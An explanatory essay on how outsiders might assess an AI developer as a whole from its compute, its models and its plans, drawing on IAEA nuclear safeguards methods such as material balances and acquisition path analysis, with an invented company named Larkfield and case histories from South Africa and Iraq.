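# Assessing an AI developer as a whole from its compute, its models and its plans

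## What it means to assess an AI developer as a whole

In a whole-developer assessment, outsiders make a single judgement about a company that builds AI systems, weighing together evidence about its computing power, its models (including unreleased ones) and its plans. The nearest precedent is nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks a country's individual plants and also reaches a yearly conclusion about its nuclear programme. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, carried out the first such assessments of AI companies in 2026.

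Outside scrutiny of AI usually covers less than a whole developer. In pre-release testing, a company gives testers a model shortly before launch, and they measure what it can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. A compliance check determines whether a company has followed a particular rule or kept a particular promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, gives these activities separate names. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. Assessment means either or both. A whole-developer assessment uses both, and adds a judgement about the company that no single test or check can support.

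The case for that extra step rests on what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an auditor examines one part correctly and then mistakes it for the whole. The most relevant kind here is portfolio blindness. Besides its flagship product, a developer usually has half-trained versions, research models, previews for partners, versions adapted to particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Testers can establish that the flagship is well controlled and miss something riskier elsewhere in the company. Rule-checking has a similar gap, since a company can follow every rule that anyone checks while doing something that no rule covers. Brundage and colleagues concede that judging the company as a whole is hard, and that a standard framework for combining the evidence still needs research.

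### Compute, models and declarations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers by adjusting them little by little as the model processes an enormous body of data. Running the model, usually called inference, means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task.

Both activities consume compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. Analysts measure it by the number of specialised chips, by the electrical power the chips draw, or in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each able to perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, and that it gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of that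 length comes to

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8\times10^{6} \approx 3\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The same chips could spend the same ninety days running a model for customers. Finding a data centre is therefore not enough to know what happens inside it, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

An internal model is one that exists inside the company, and may be in use there, but has not been released. Writers define the category differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses "internal deployment" for any deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count any model that a developer uses for AI research, for generating training data, for testing other models or for maintaining its core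 infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Their definition can therefore include a public model with unusual powers inside the company, which a definition limited to unreleased models would leave out. An assessor has to look at such uses whichever definition applies.

When a company releases a model, users find faults, journalists write about them, and the company often responds. Internal use "generates no such signals", according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which contrasts this with the drug industry, where companies submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. Outsiders therefore learn about internal models largely from declarations, which are what the company states about its activities, whether or not it is required to.

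### Three facts about one company

Larkfield is an invented developer whose recent models are small, cheap to run and well behind the leading ones. Its stock of chips has grown from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. Its chief executive has announced a programme to automate the company's own research, using models to design experiments, write the code and interpret the results.

A tester who saw only the releases would conclude that Larkfield is behind and poses little danger. That may be true of the models tested, but Larkfield chose which ones to release. An analyst who saw only the chips could find several innocent explanations for them. Larkfield may have more customers, it may rent capacity to another firm, or half the chips may be in a warehouse waiting for a power connection. The announcement alone is even weaker evidence, because companies announce programmes to attract staff and investors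 and may lack the means to carry them out.

Each fact rules out some innocent explanations for the others. Small, cheap models should not need 60,000 chips unless a great many people use them. A research programme run by AI models could use that capacity inside the company, where no customer would see it. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research would also probably release only modest ones. The most likely single explanation is now that Larkfield has an internal model stronger than anything it has released, though no single fact suggested this. Charnock and colleagues make a related inference that shifts of computing power and staff towards internal use can signal how fast a company is automating AI research.

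The inference can still be wrong. Perhaps one of the cheap models became very popular, serving customers now takes up most of the new chips, and the research programme is very small. To decide between the two explanations, the assessor needs an account of where the compute goes. Suppose Larkfield declares that serving customers uses 25,000 chips and training its announced models uses another 10,000. The remaining 25,000 are the compute residual, the estimated available compute minus all declared uses. Brundage and colleagues note that such a gap could mean that a company does not fully understand its own activities, or that it is trying to mislead its auditors.

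Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to combine three views of a company, but theirs are models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, meaning who decides what, under which incentives and with what safeguards. Plans would fall partly under governance. They deserve separate treatment because an assessor can compare the other evidence with them, for example by asking whether the hardware on order fits the stated purpose. Nuclear inspectors do something similar. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, one aim of the agency's evaluation is to check whether a State's declarations about its nuclear "programme and plans" fit everything else the agency knows.

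### Correctness and completeness

A company's declaration can be incorrect, meaning that something in it is false, or incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something the company should have declared. Suppose Larkfield submits a list of 40 training runs, with the size and purpose of each. The list is incorrect if it misdescribes any of those runs, and incomplete if Larkfield did another run that it should have listed.

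Completeness is much the harder of the two to establish, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that four of the 40 entries are false and the assessors examine ten, picked at random. The chance that at least one false entry is among the ten is

$$1-\binom{36}{10}\Big/\binom{40}{10}\approx 0.70,$$

and if they examine twenty it rises to about 0.95. They must also recognise the false entry when they have it in front of them, which is why the IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, builds detection probability out of both the chance of selecting a defective item and the chance of identifying it as defective. But more work reliably buys more confidence. A run that Larkfield left off the list has no chance of selection at all, even if the assessors examine all 40 entries.

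Assessors have to look beyond the list to find it, and there are at least two places to check. Baker and colleagues mention unaccounted-for compute inside declared data centres, and entire data centres that are undeclared. A company with something to hide would choose whichever place made detection less likely. If assessors would catch hidden work nine times in ten at a declared site but only three times in ten at a secret one, their real chance of detecting it is closer to three in ten. Baker and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb, since a company might also hide a little in both places.

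An assessor must first decide what belongs on the list. In the IAEA's usage, "undeclared" material is material that a State had a duty to declare, so a legal agreement defines what a complete list contains. AI companies have no equivalent agreement. California and the European Union both have rules that touch on internal use of the most capable models, but Charnock and colleagues observe that neither specifies what information about that use a developer should disclose. The assessor therefore has to draw the line. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" activity, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months. Such a threshold makes the search feasible, because thousands of chips need buildings and electricity. But it leaves out small-scale uses of a very capable model, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is not clear such a model has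 to run at scale to be dangerous.

Nobody can prove that an assessment has found everything, even within its scope. The IAEA accepts that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible assurances", and those assessing a whole AI developer can hardly promise more.

### Three streams of information

The IAEA sorts its information about a State into three groups by source. The first is what the State provides in declarations and reports. The second is what the agency collects through its own work, such as inspections and calculations on nuclear accounts. The third is everything else, including satellite images, scientific papers, trade records, news reports and tips from other governments. The agency first checks whether the State's declarations agree with one another, then whether they agree with what it has collected itself, and it raises any inconsistency with the State.

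In Larkfield's case, assessors would use one stream to answer questions raised by another. The company declares 60,000 chips at two sites. Assessors visit both and count the chips, which tests whether the declaration is correct. A satellite image shows cooling equipment going up at a third site, which Larkfield never mentioned. The image bears on whether the declaration is complete, which counting chips at the two declared sites could not test. Larkfield then produces a lease showing that the third building belongs to a tenant. Here the declaration corrects the open source, and the assessors can go and check the lease.

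Agreement between streams is worth less when they share an origin. A newspaper may have got Larkfield's chip count from Larkfield's press office, in which case the assessor has counted one source twice. Assessors can best protect against this by taking their own measurements, but such measurements are scarce in AI. The IAEA gets the great majority of its information from States and can test it through its own inspections. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments in AI rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. An AI assessor may therefore lack both a full declaration from the developer and an independent measurement to check it against.

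### Which nuclear tools could carry over

How much of the nuclear toolkit would work on AI is the subject of a study by Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. It passes over the well-worn argument about whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI" and goes through the agency's tools one at a time. Krawec took 24 tools from the three streams and looked for a counterpart to each in two areas, model development and compute. She judged them on four kinds of feasibility:

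- technical: how complex the tool would be to put in place;
- institutional: whether one party could develop it alone or many would have to cooperate;
- political: who would be interested, willing and able to implement it;
- temporal: whether it could exist within about a year or would take many years.

Krawec rates a database of open sources highest of the three tools she discusses at length. The IAEA's version searches the web for chosen keywords, updates twice a day and tags each item by country, facility and likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item by hand. A version covering AI could gather release announcements, patents, research papers and shipping data on computing hardware. She rates the tool highly mainly because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent, though she accepts that its coverage would be incomplete.

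Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Since 1993 the IAEA has run a scheme in which States report material and trade they are not obliged to declare. AI developers already do something comparable when they publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec suggests that they add summaries of compute use, incident reports and the results of attempts to break their safeguards. All of this depends on the companies' willingness to report.

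Nuclear facilities must provide an itemised list of all their nuclear material. The AI equivalent, a hardware inventory, would be a confidential list of every chip, server, memory unit and cooling system in a data centre. Krawec considers the idea sound but sees no prospect of it in the short term, because it would require a central body with the power to demand the list.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce each tool, not how much it would reveal. Ranking the tools by how much they would reveal might well reverse the order. A public database would have included Larkfield's announcement and perhaps its new building, but only something like an inventory, joined to records of use, would establish what the 25,000 unexplained chips are doing. The low rating also depends on assuming a compulsory, central regime. A company could instead show its hardware records to an auditor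 under contract, and Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation records in the access they propose for audits of the companies closest to the state of the art.

Assessing a company like Larkfield therefore raises three questions. What can outsiders learn about its compute, models and plans, whether through legal powers or with the company's consent? Can they combine such different kinds of evidence into one judgement? And how far can anyone trust that judgement when the company supplied much of the evidence and may have left something out?

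## How nuclear inspectors reach one conclusion about a country

For about two decades after it began inspecting under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checked the plants that each State had declared rather than judging the country as a whole. Each year it reported that it had found no diversion of the nuclear material there. In 1991, Iraq was found to have a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. According to Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, the agency had always had the authority to look further, because its standard agreement covers "all" nuclear material in a State's peaceful activities. In practice it had concentrated on what States chose to declare.

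The agency wrote its first State evaluation report in 1995. Since 2004 it has used the term "State-level concept" for planning and judging its inspections by considering a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. State evaluation is the continuing process of weighing the evidence. The agency collects information, works out how the country could obtain material for a weapon, plans the year's inspections, follows up on inconsistencies, and draws a conclusion.

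### Collecting and checking the information

According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency received around 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports from States each year. It also received some 2,100 declarations under additional protocols, which are supplementary agreements that give inspectors wider access.

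Many of the checks compare two records that should agree. A State's report of a shipment abroad should match the receiving State's report. If two States run a research project together, both should declare it. The agency also compares a State's reported stock of depleted uranium with a database of radiotherapy centres, because hospital equipment may contain depleted uranium shielding.

The second stream is the agency's own work. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Some samples are swipes from surfaces, and specialists check whether the particles on them fit the processes the State has declared at that location. When a particle does not fit, they look for a mistake of their own, such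 as a mislabelled sample or laboratory contamination, and raise the discrepancy with the State if it remains.

Open sources need more sorting. Software gathers much of the material for the database that Krawec would like to copy for AI, and the agency adds scientific literature, patents, trade data and company websites. It also bought more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025. Analysts then decide what to keep. An analyst who finds an article about experiments in converting uranium from one chemical form to another asks whether the journal is reputable, whether the results contain technical flaws and whether the experimenters used nuclear material. If the article is relevant to safeguards, the agency may write to the State or send inspectors; otherwise it takes the article no further. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports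 that machine learning now helps with the collecting. Much still depends on the analysts, because an item they wrongly discard will not reach the people who evaluate the country.

Other governments also give the IAEA information about a State, including intelligence. The IAEA describes this as a very small part of the information it holds. Some of it has proved accurate and some has lacked credibility.

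### The material balance

For declared material, the agency's main tool is a form of bookkeeping. Uranium and plutonium do not appear from nowhere or vanish, so what a plant had at the start of a period, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal what is there at the end. The difference has the name "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{inputs} - \text{outputs}) - \text{closing stock}.$$

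Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. It should have 250 kg left, but inspectors find 248 kg, so the MUF is 2 kg. Whether that matters depends on how well anyone can measure plutonium in powders, liquids and scrap. If each of the four figures has a typical error of 0.2 per cent, and the errors are independent, the typical error of the difference is

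$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.4^2 + 2^2 + 1.9^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 2.8\ \text{kg}.$$

A difference of 2 kg is then unremarkable. A difference of 8 kg would be nearly three times the typical error and would need an explanation. Eight kilograms is also what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. But in a plant ten times as large, measured just as carefully, the typical error grows to 28 kg, and inspectors could not distinguish an 8 kg loss from measurement error. Badly calibrated scales increase the error further, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out.

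The IAEA prepares such a balance for every plant that handles more than one significant quantity in loose form. It also uses statistics to separate the operator's measurement errors from those of its own inspectors. Cameras and seals help where the balance is too imprecise, since they can show that nobody moved the material between inspections. None of these methods detects material that was never recorded.

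### Mapping the routes to a weapon

The IAEA assigns each State with a safeguards agreement a State evaluation group, a team of agency staff led by a country officer. The group looks for undeclared activity by working out what the State would have to do to obtain weapons material, a method called acquisition path analysis. Each path is a series of technically plausible steps, and the group sets the technical objective of detecting each step if it happens. The IAEA illustrates this with a State that has declared a research reactor and a uranium conversion plant.

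| Step on the path | Where it would happen | What inspectors try to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove uranium | Declared conversion plant | Missing uranium |
| Make the uranium into targets for a reactor | Undeclared workshop | Secret manufacture of targets |
| Irradiate the targets to produce plutonium | Declared research reactor | Misuse of the reactor |
| Separate the plutonium from the targets | Undeclared plant | Secret reprocessing |

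The State has to complete all four steps, so the inspectors can detect the path by catching any one of them. If they had an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting each step, they would detect the path with probability $1-0.8^4 \approx 0.59$. The true figure would probably be lower, because a State that hides one step well is likely to hide the others well too. Even so, several modest checks along one path can be more useful than a single thorough one, provided the same trick does not defeat them all.

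The analysis covers how long each path would take, but not whether the State wants a weapon. Since the IAEA finished a revision in 2024, teams have used standard estimates of the time needed to process a significant quantity, based on a model secret plant. They group paths by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Short paths and those involving the most sensitive material get more frequent and intensive checks. The team assigns each technical objective a performance target, then chooses inspections and desk work that should meet it. Several levels of management and a committee review the resulting approach before the head of the safeguards department approves it.

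An annual plan turns the approach into a list of activities. According to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the plan for most States has to cover every objective on every plausible path, but the plan for a State that has already received the broader conclusion may cover a selection each year. This makes some sense, because spent reactor fuel is less worrying where inspectors are confident that no hidden plant exists to extract the plutonium. The risk is that inspectors look less hard this year because of last year's favourable judgement, which is one reason the agency has to keep re-examining that judgement.

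### From an inconsistency to a conclusion

When something does not fit, the agency first asks the State about it. A letter may settle it, or inspectors may need to visit. If the State's answers leave the agency unable to do its job, a comprehensive safeguards agreement (the standard agreement for States without nuclear weapons) also allows "special inspections", though the agency has rarely used them. The team also checks whether the year's planned activities took place and met their objectives, and may add more if they fell short.

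The team then sets out its analysis and findings in a State evaluation report. The director of the relevant division has to approve the report, and a departmental committee reviews it and recommends a conclusion to the Director General. He reports the conclusions for all States to the Board of Governors, the body of member governments that oversees the agency. The team therefore does not make the final decision, although all the reviewers belong to the same organisation.

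The agency can draw one of two conclusions about a State with a comprehensive agreement. The narrower one is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which requires that the agency has found no sign that anyone diverted it. The broader one is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For that, the agency must also have finished evaluating whether the State has undeclared material or activities, and found no sign of either.

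The agency draws the broader conclusion only for States that also have an additional protocol in force. The protocol requires a State to describe every part of its nuclear industry, from mines to waste, along with related research and its manufacture of sensitive equipment. It also lets inspectors visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and collect environmental samples outside declared locations.

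Such access matters because finding nothing is more reassuring when inspectors would have been likely to detect a hidden plant. Suppose that one in ten of some group of States has such a plant, and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they would detect a plant 80 per cent of the time, a year without findings lowers the chance that a given State in the group has one from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If they would detect it only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. The IAEA applies the same reasoning without the numbers. It has a duty to look for undeclared material in every State with a comprehensive agreement, but says that without the protocol it lacks the means to give credible assurance that there is none.

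Signing the protocol does not automatically bring a State the broader conclusion. According to an EU statement to the Board (2026), the agency drew that conclusion for 75 States for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 with both agreements in force. The total was also 75 in 2024, when 137 States had both agreements and 61 received only the narrower conclusion, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025).

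A State can also fail to receive the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. The EU regretted that the agency again could not draw it for Ukraine. Inspectors had found nothing to suggest a weapons effort there, but conditions beyond the government's control kept them from verifying some declared material.

The IAEA sometimes draws no conclusion about a country. In mid-2025, thirteen States still had an old version of an agreement for countries with little nuclear material. That version suspends the IAEA's right to inspect, so the agency no longer draws conclusions about those States. It also drew no conclusion about part of Iran's declared material for 2025, and the IAEA (2026) had warned Iran that it could not rule out diversion without reports and access. An assessor who must always publish a verdict would be tempted to treat missing evidence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

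### The dispute over judging States as a whole

In 2012 some member governments objected to the State-level concept and to how the agency's staff had explained it. Mayhew describes the disagreement as heated. The agency responded with a report in August 2013, which prompted more questions. It then held six technical meetings with governments and published a much longer paper in August 2014.

The governments stood to lose a fixed checklist. Since the late 1980s, the agency's "Safeguards Criteria" had specified how often inspectors should visit each type of plant and what they should do there. The IAEA argued that this encouraged staff to complete the listed activities without asking what they were for. But with a checklist, inspectors treat similar plants the same way, and a government can see when they depart from it. An approach tailored to each country gives more discretion to whoever designs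 it.

That was the basis of the complaint about subjectivity. The agency replied that its staff would consider only six factors about a State:

- its type of agreement and its most recent conclusion;
- its nuclear industry and related technical capabilities;
- the technical capability of its own system for accounting for nuclear material;
- the agency's ability to use particular measures there, such as unannounced inspections;
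- its cooperation with the agency;
- the agency's past experience of inspecting it.

The IAEA promised to assess these factors objectively, to leave politics out and not to use them to grade States. That promise is most convincing for factors like the number of reactors, which anyone can count. Cooperation is harder to assess objectively. The agency judges it by such things as whether reports arrive on time and whether the State helps to resolve anomalies, but a government that insists on its legal rights might look unhelpful to the inspector it is arguing with. In *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper from a Russian-American expert dialogue, Bytchkov and Cooley list doubts about the objectivity of this factor among the concerns that remained after 2014.

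The complaint about unequal treatment was that two countries with identical legal duties might face different amounts of inspection. The IAEA accepted that they might, but argued that equal treatment means pursuing the same objectives by the same procedure, which will lead to different inspections in countries with different nuclear industries. It added that the concept gave it no new legal rights and was not meant to shift the burden from one group of States to another. The argument seems right in principle, since it would make little sense to inspect a country with one research reactor in the same way as a country that enriches uranium. Outsiders would need to compare the agency's approaches to different countries to find out whether it treats similar cases alike in practice.

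Governments also worried that a rival's intelligence service could steer the inspectors by feeding them allegations. The agency answered that it had used such information since the early 1990s, that it checked every item, and that it went to the accused State before taking any other step. These safeguards make it harder for a false tip to determine a conclusion, but they protect less against selective tips, which may be accurate and still draw attention towards one country and away from another.

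Bytchkov and Cooley make the more basic criticism that the agency keeps its approach to each State secret, even from the State itself, and that no independent body had assessed how well the approaches work. They add that path analysis still depends on each team's view of what a country could do and how quickly. They wanted performance targets and a comparison of approaches across countries. The IAEA has since introduced targets and standard time estimates, and by mid-2025 it had applied the revised method to 45 States. By its own assessment, the results are reproducible, but the country approaches remain internal documents.

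### What changes when the subject is an AI company

Path analysis carries over to AI fairly easily. Suppose assessors want to know whether Larkfield, the invented developer with 25,000 unexplained chips, could be using a powerful internal model to automate its research. Larkfield would need to free up enough chips, train the model, test it and put it to work. The assessors could look for each step separately, in chip allocation, electricity use, testing records and how its researchers write code. They could do this without deciding what Larkfield's managers intend, but they would need to define the end of the path. Nuclear inspectors define it as a quantity of nuclear material in kilograms, and nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI.

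The material balance carries over much less well to AI. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortage that a stocktake can find, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. The compute needed for a given ability can also vary, since better training methods can produce it with fewer FLOP. Chips come closer to a conserved material, and a compute residual is worth calculating because an hour that a chip spends on one job is no longer available for another.

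Companies are harder to assess than States in one way, because they can rent computers in another country, move a project into a subsidiary or merge with a competitor, so what is being assessed may change during the work. They are also easier to assess in that every company is subject to a government that could compel it to open its records, and no State is in quite that position.

The closest nuclear parallel to a leading AI developer today may be one of the five nuclear-weapon States. These States have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which the agency applies safeguards only to material in selected facilities and draws a conclusion only about that material. Similarly, if a developer chooses which models outsiders may test, they can draw conclusions only about those models.

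The IAEA inspects nuclear material more often if someone could turn it into a weapon quickly. Under the Safeguards Criteria, it set the interval at one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for spent fuel, and a year for material that needs much more processing. Annual reports alone would be too infrequent for AI, because a developer can train a model and start using it internally between one report and the next. Under the IAEA's rule, assessors would check a developer's largest training runs and its internal use of new models every few weeks, and review slower matters annually. The rule is harder to apply to AI because a company can give an existing model wider permissions in an afternoon, whereas physics and engineering limit how fast anyone can process plutonium.

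The lack of a treaty is harder to work around. A safeguards agreement sets out what a State must declare, where inspectors may go and whom the agency tells if the State refuses. A contract between a company and its auditors could include versions of all three, and Krawec's study suggests that some useful tools need no treaty. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company has less reason to sign if it has more to hide.

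These differences make a serious case against the nuclear analogy. Inspectors can track and measure a physical material that is scarce and hard to make. The same AI model may help one person write software and another attack it, and no laboratory test can separate peaceful from dangerous use as an isotope measurement can. A sceptic would add that a finding modelled on the broader conclusion might seem as authoritative as the IAEA's without being backed by the same rights of access. The history is also discouraging. The agency approved its standard comprehensive agreement in the early 1970s, but governments gave it the additional protocol only in 1997, in response to the failure in Iraq.

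Defenders can concede most of this, because their best argument is about method. The agency combines sources that may each mislead, tests declarations against independent evidence and limits its conclusion to what its access can support. None of these steps requires a conserved material. Brundage and colleagues propose audits based on similar reasoning, and assessors can still look for the physical chips and buildings used in a large training run. An auditor inside a company might also read logs and internal messages of a kind that nuclear inspectors would not expect a government to show them.

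The defenders are right about the procedure, but for now it can support only a limited conclusion, as the sceptics argue. With Larkfield's full cooperation, an assessor could reasonably report that the company's declarations were accurate. To report that nothing important was missing, the assessor would need a counterpart to the additional protocol, with the right to look in places Larkfield had not listed.

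## How inspectors judged disputed programmes in South Africa, Iraq and Iran

In South Africa, Iraq and Iran, inspectors had to judge whole programmes that had run for years without them. Each government controlled the records and places that held most of the evidence, as an AI company would.

### South Africa's first inventory

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA a first inventory of its nuclear material and plants that October. The inventory included several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or HEU. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. HEU contains at least 20 per cent, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

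Inspectors could weigh and sample this uranium to check whether the inventory was correct. The agency's member governments also wanted to know whether the inventory was complete, which depended on how much two enrichment plants had produced since the 1970s.

The South African government did not mention that it had built six nuclear weapons and begun a seventh. Before the inspectors came, it had taken them apart and melted down the uranium, which it then declared. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, argued that South Africa had no duty to reveal a programme it had already ended, because the treaty is forward-looking and the request to the IAEA covered only material and facilities. On that reading, an inventory could be complete without showing what the uranium had been used for.

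South Africa first offered the operating records of its pilot plant, which had produced the highly enriched uranium. The inspectors thought these were not enough, so they obtained accounts from both plants, figures for electricity use and a history of imports. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), safeguards agreements require States to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

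The team began with a balance of uranium-235, comparing the amount fed into each plant with the amount that came out. Such a balance is delicate because an enrichment plant makes far more waste, in the form of depleted uranium, than product. Suppose a plant takes in 200 tonnes of natural uranium containing 1,420 kg of uranium-235, and makes one tonne of product with a 68 per cent share. The product holds 680 kg of the isotope, so the 199 tonnes of waste should hold the other 740 kg, a share of about 0.37 per cent. If the operators misjudge that share by only 0.03 percentage points, the balance is wrong by

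$$199{,}000\ \text{kg} \times 0.0003 \approx 60\ \text{kg}.$$

Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, puts the HEU in the seven weapon cores at 385 kg, or about 55 kg each, so an accounting error of 55 kg could hide a whole weapon. South Africa's operators considered their waste almost worthless and had no formal programme for measuring it. The balances for both plants showed apparent discrepancies, and the IAEA thought the poor accounting might explain them.

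As a second test, an IAEA analyst estimated how much HEU the pilot plant could have made. He reconstructed 15 years of its operation with a hand calculator, allowing for shutdowns and for chemical losses peculiar to South Africa's process. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American national laboratory, he recalls that he did not know the declared quantity until he had given his own estimate. This mattered because an analyst who knows the expected answer can easily keep adjusting the assumptions until the estimate matches.

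The records might have been forged. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country, but it let the inspectors take some samples. Agencies from several countries, including the FBI, dated the samples from the ink and other features, and PNNL's interviewees recall that the dates were all correct. The analyst had never doubted the papers, because he had come to recognise the habits of each person who kept them.

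In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete, and disclosed the two discrepancies. A year later, after four more visits, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that the discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk substantially, and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's possible HEU output was consistent with the declaration. The balance for the larger plant, which made only low-enriched uranium, remained unresolved. The second wording is stronger because the agency now had its own estimate of production to compare with South Africa's figure.

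A visit to Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, had already shown that inspectors could find no evidence of nuclear testing and still miss preparations for it. The team asked to go there because of information it had received. It saw a corrugated-metal building, heard that the air force used it as a store and workshop, took samples, and found no evidence of testing. Stumpf later disclosed that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated-iron shed at the site, over one of two shafts drilled for underground tests. The inspectors had very probably stood above a test shaft without knowing it. Their finding was still correct, because South Africa never carried out the test.

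President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993. IAEA inspectors then audited the HEU that had gone to the weapons makers and concluded that all of it had been returned. They also compared the serial numbers of surviving parts with the log books for each weapon. One inspector told PNNL that if de Klerk had not disclosed the programme, the agency would have had to raise the matter itself, because South Africa had made far more HEU than its research reactor could explain. Later evidence has supported the main conclusion. Albright reports that the IAEA and South Africa spent years measuring small quantities of HEU in thousands of waste drums, and that this added relatively little to the declared stock.

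### Iraq's missing weapons

Inspectors in Iraq had much poorer records to work from. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its longer-range missiles, under international supervision. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on the rest.

Iraq declared its chemical weapons and missiles but denied having a nuclear or biological programme. It disguised its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, as a civilian factory, and admitted large-scale production of biological agents only in July 1995, when UNSCOM already had overwhelming evidence. The following month, the general who had run Iraq's weapons industries defected, and Iraq handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm.

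Iraq also said that it had secretly destroyed many of its weapons, and most of the paperwork, in the summer of 1991. UNSCOM found the remains of bombs and warheads at the places Iraq named, but could not tell how much bulk agent Iraq had destroyed there. It therefore had to draw up balances of roughly this kind:

$$\text{unexplained amount} = \text{estimated production} - \text{confirmed use and destruction}.$$

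A hidden stock would make this amount larger, but so would an overestimate of production, or agent that Iraq used, spilled or destroyed without keeping records. The calculation cannot separate these causes.

UNSCOM's inspections ended in 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, began work in November 2002 and set out the questions still open in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, dated 6 March 2003. Its staff drew about 100 issues from a database of about a million entries and grouped them into 29 clusters. For each cluster they gave Iraq's account, UNSCOM's findings, their own assessment and the steps Iraq could take to settle it. The steps were meant to protect Iraq from inspectors who might keep asking for more evidence after it had supplied what they first requested.

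Anthrax was one of the most serious issues. Iraq declared that it had produced 8,445 litres in total, and an annual report from Al Hakam matched Iraq's figure for 1990. UNMOVIC doubted the rest of the account.

| Iraq's claim | Evidence against it | UNMOVIC's inference |
|---|---|---|
| Production ended in 1990 | Anthrax traces at a vaccine plant, a scientist's testimony that its fermenters ran in January 1991, and missing growth medium | Iraq probably made about 7,000 litres more |
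| Bulk agent stayed at Al Hakam during the war | An order to evacuate dangerous materials, and information that UNMOVIC did not publish | About 10,000 litres of anthrax were stored elsewhere |
| Iraq destroyed the bulk agent at Al Hakam in July and August 1991 | Inspectors were already in Iraq and might have arrived at any time | This destruction probably did not happen as described |

Iraq said that 167 kg of yeast extract had been lost or stolen, and making another 7,000 litres of anthrax would have used about 140 kg. UNMOVIC concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had not been destroyed and might still exist.

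The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, found no such stock. In its main report, published in 2004, it judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining bulk biological agent in 1991 or 1992, though it could not document that the destruction was complete. Iraqi scientists told its investigators that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had kept quiet because they feared his reaction. If they were telling the truth, UNMOVIC was right to reject Iraq's story about Al Hakam. But it was wrong to treat the flaws in that story as strong evidence that the anthrax still existed.

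The balances for other agents should have encouraged caution. Iraq declared more than 2,000 litres of aflatoxin, a fungal poison, but UNSCOM calculated that it could have made only about half that amount. For botulinum toxin, UNSCOM thought production might have been at least double the declared amount, so Iraq's figures were evidently unreliable in both directions. UNMOVIC expected any botulinum toxin left from 1991 to have lost most or all of its strength, so even a large gap in the records could pose little danger.

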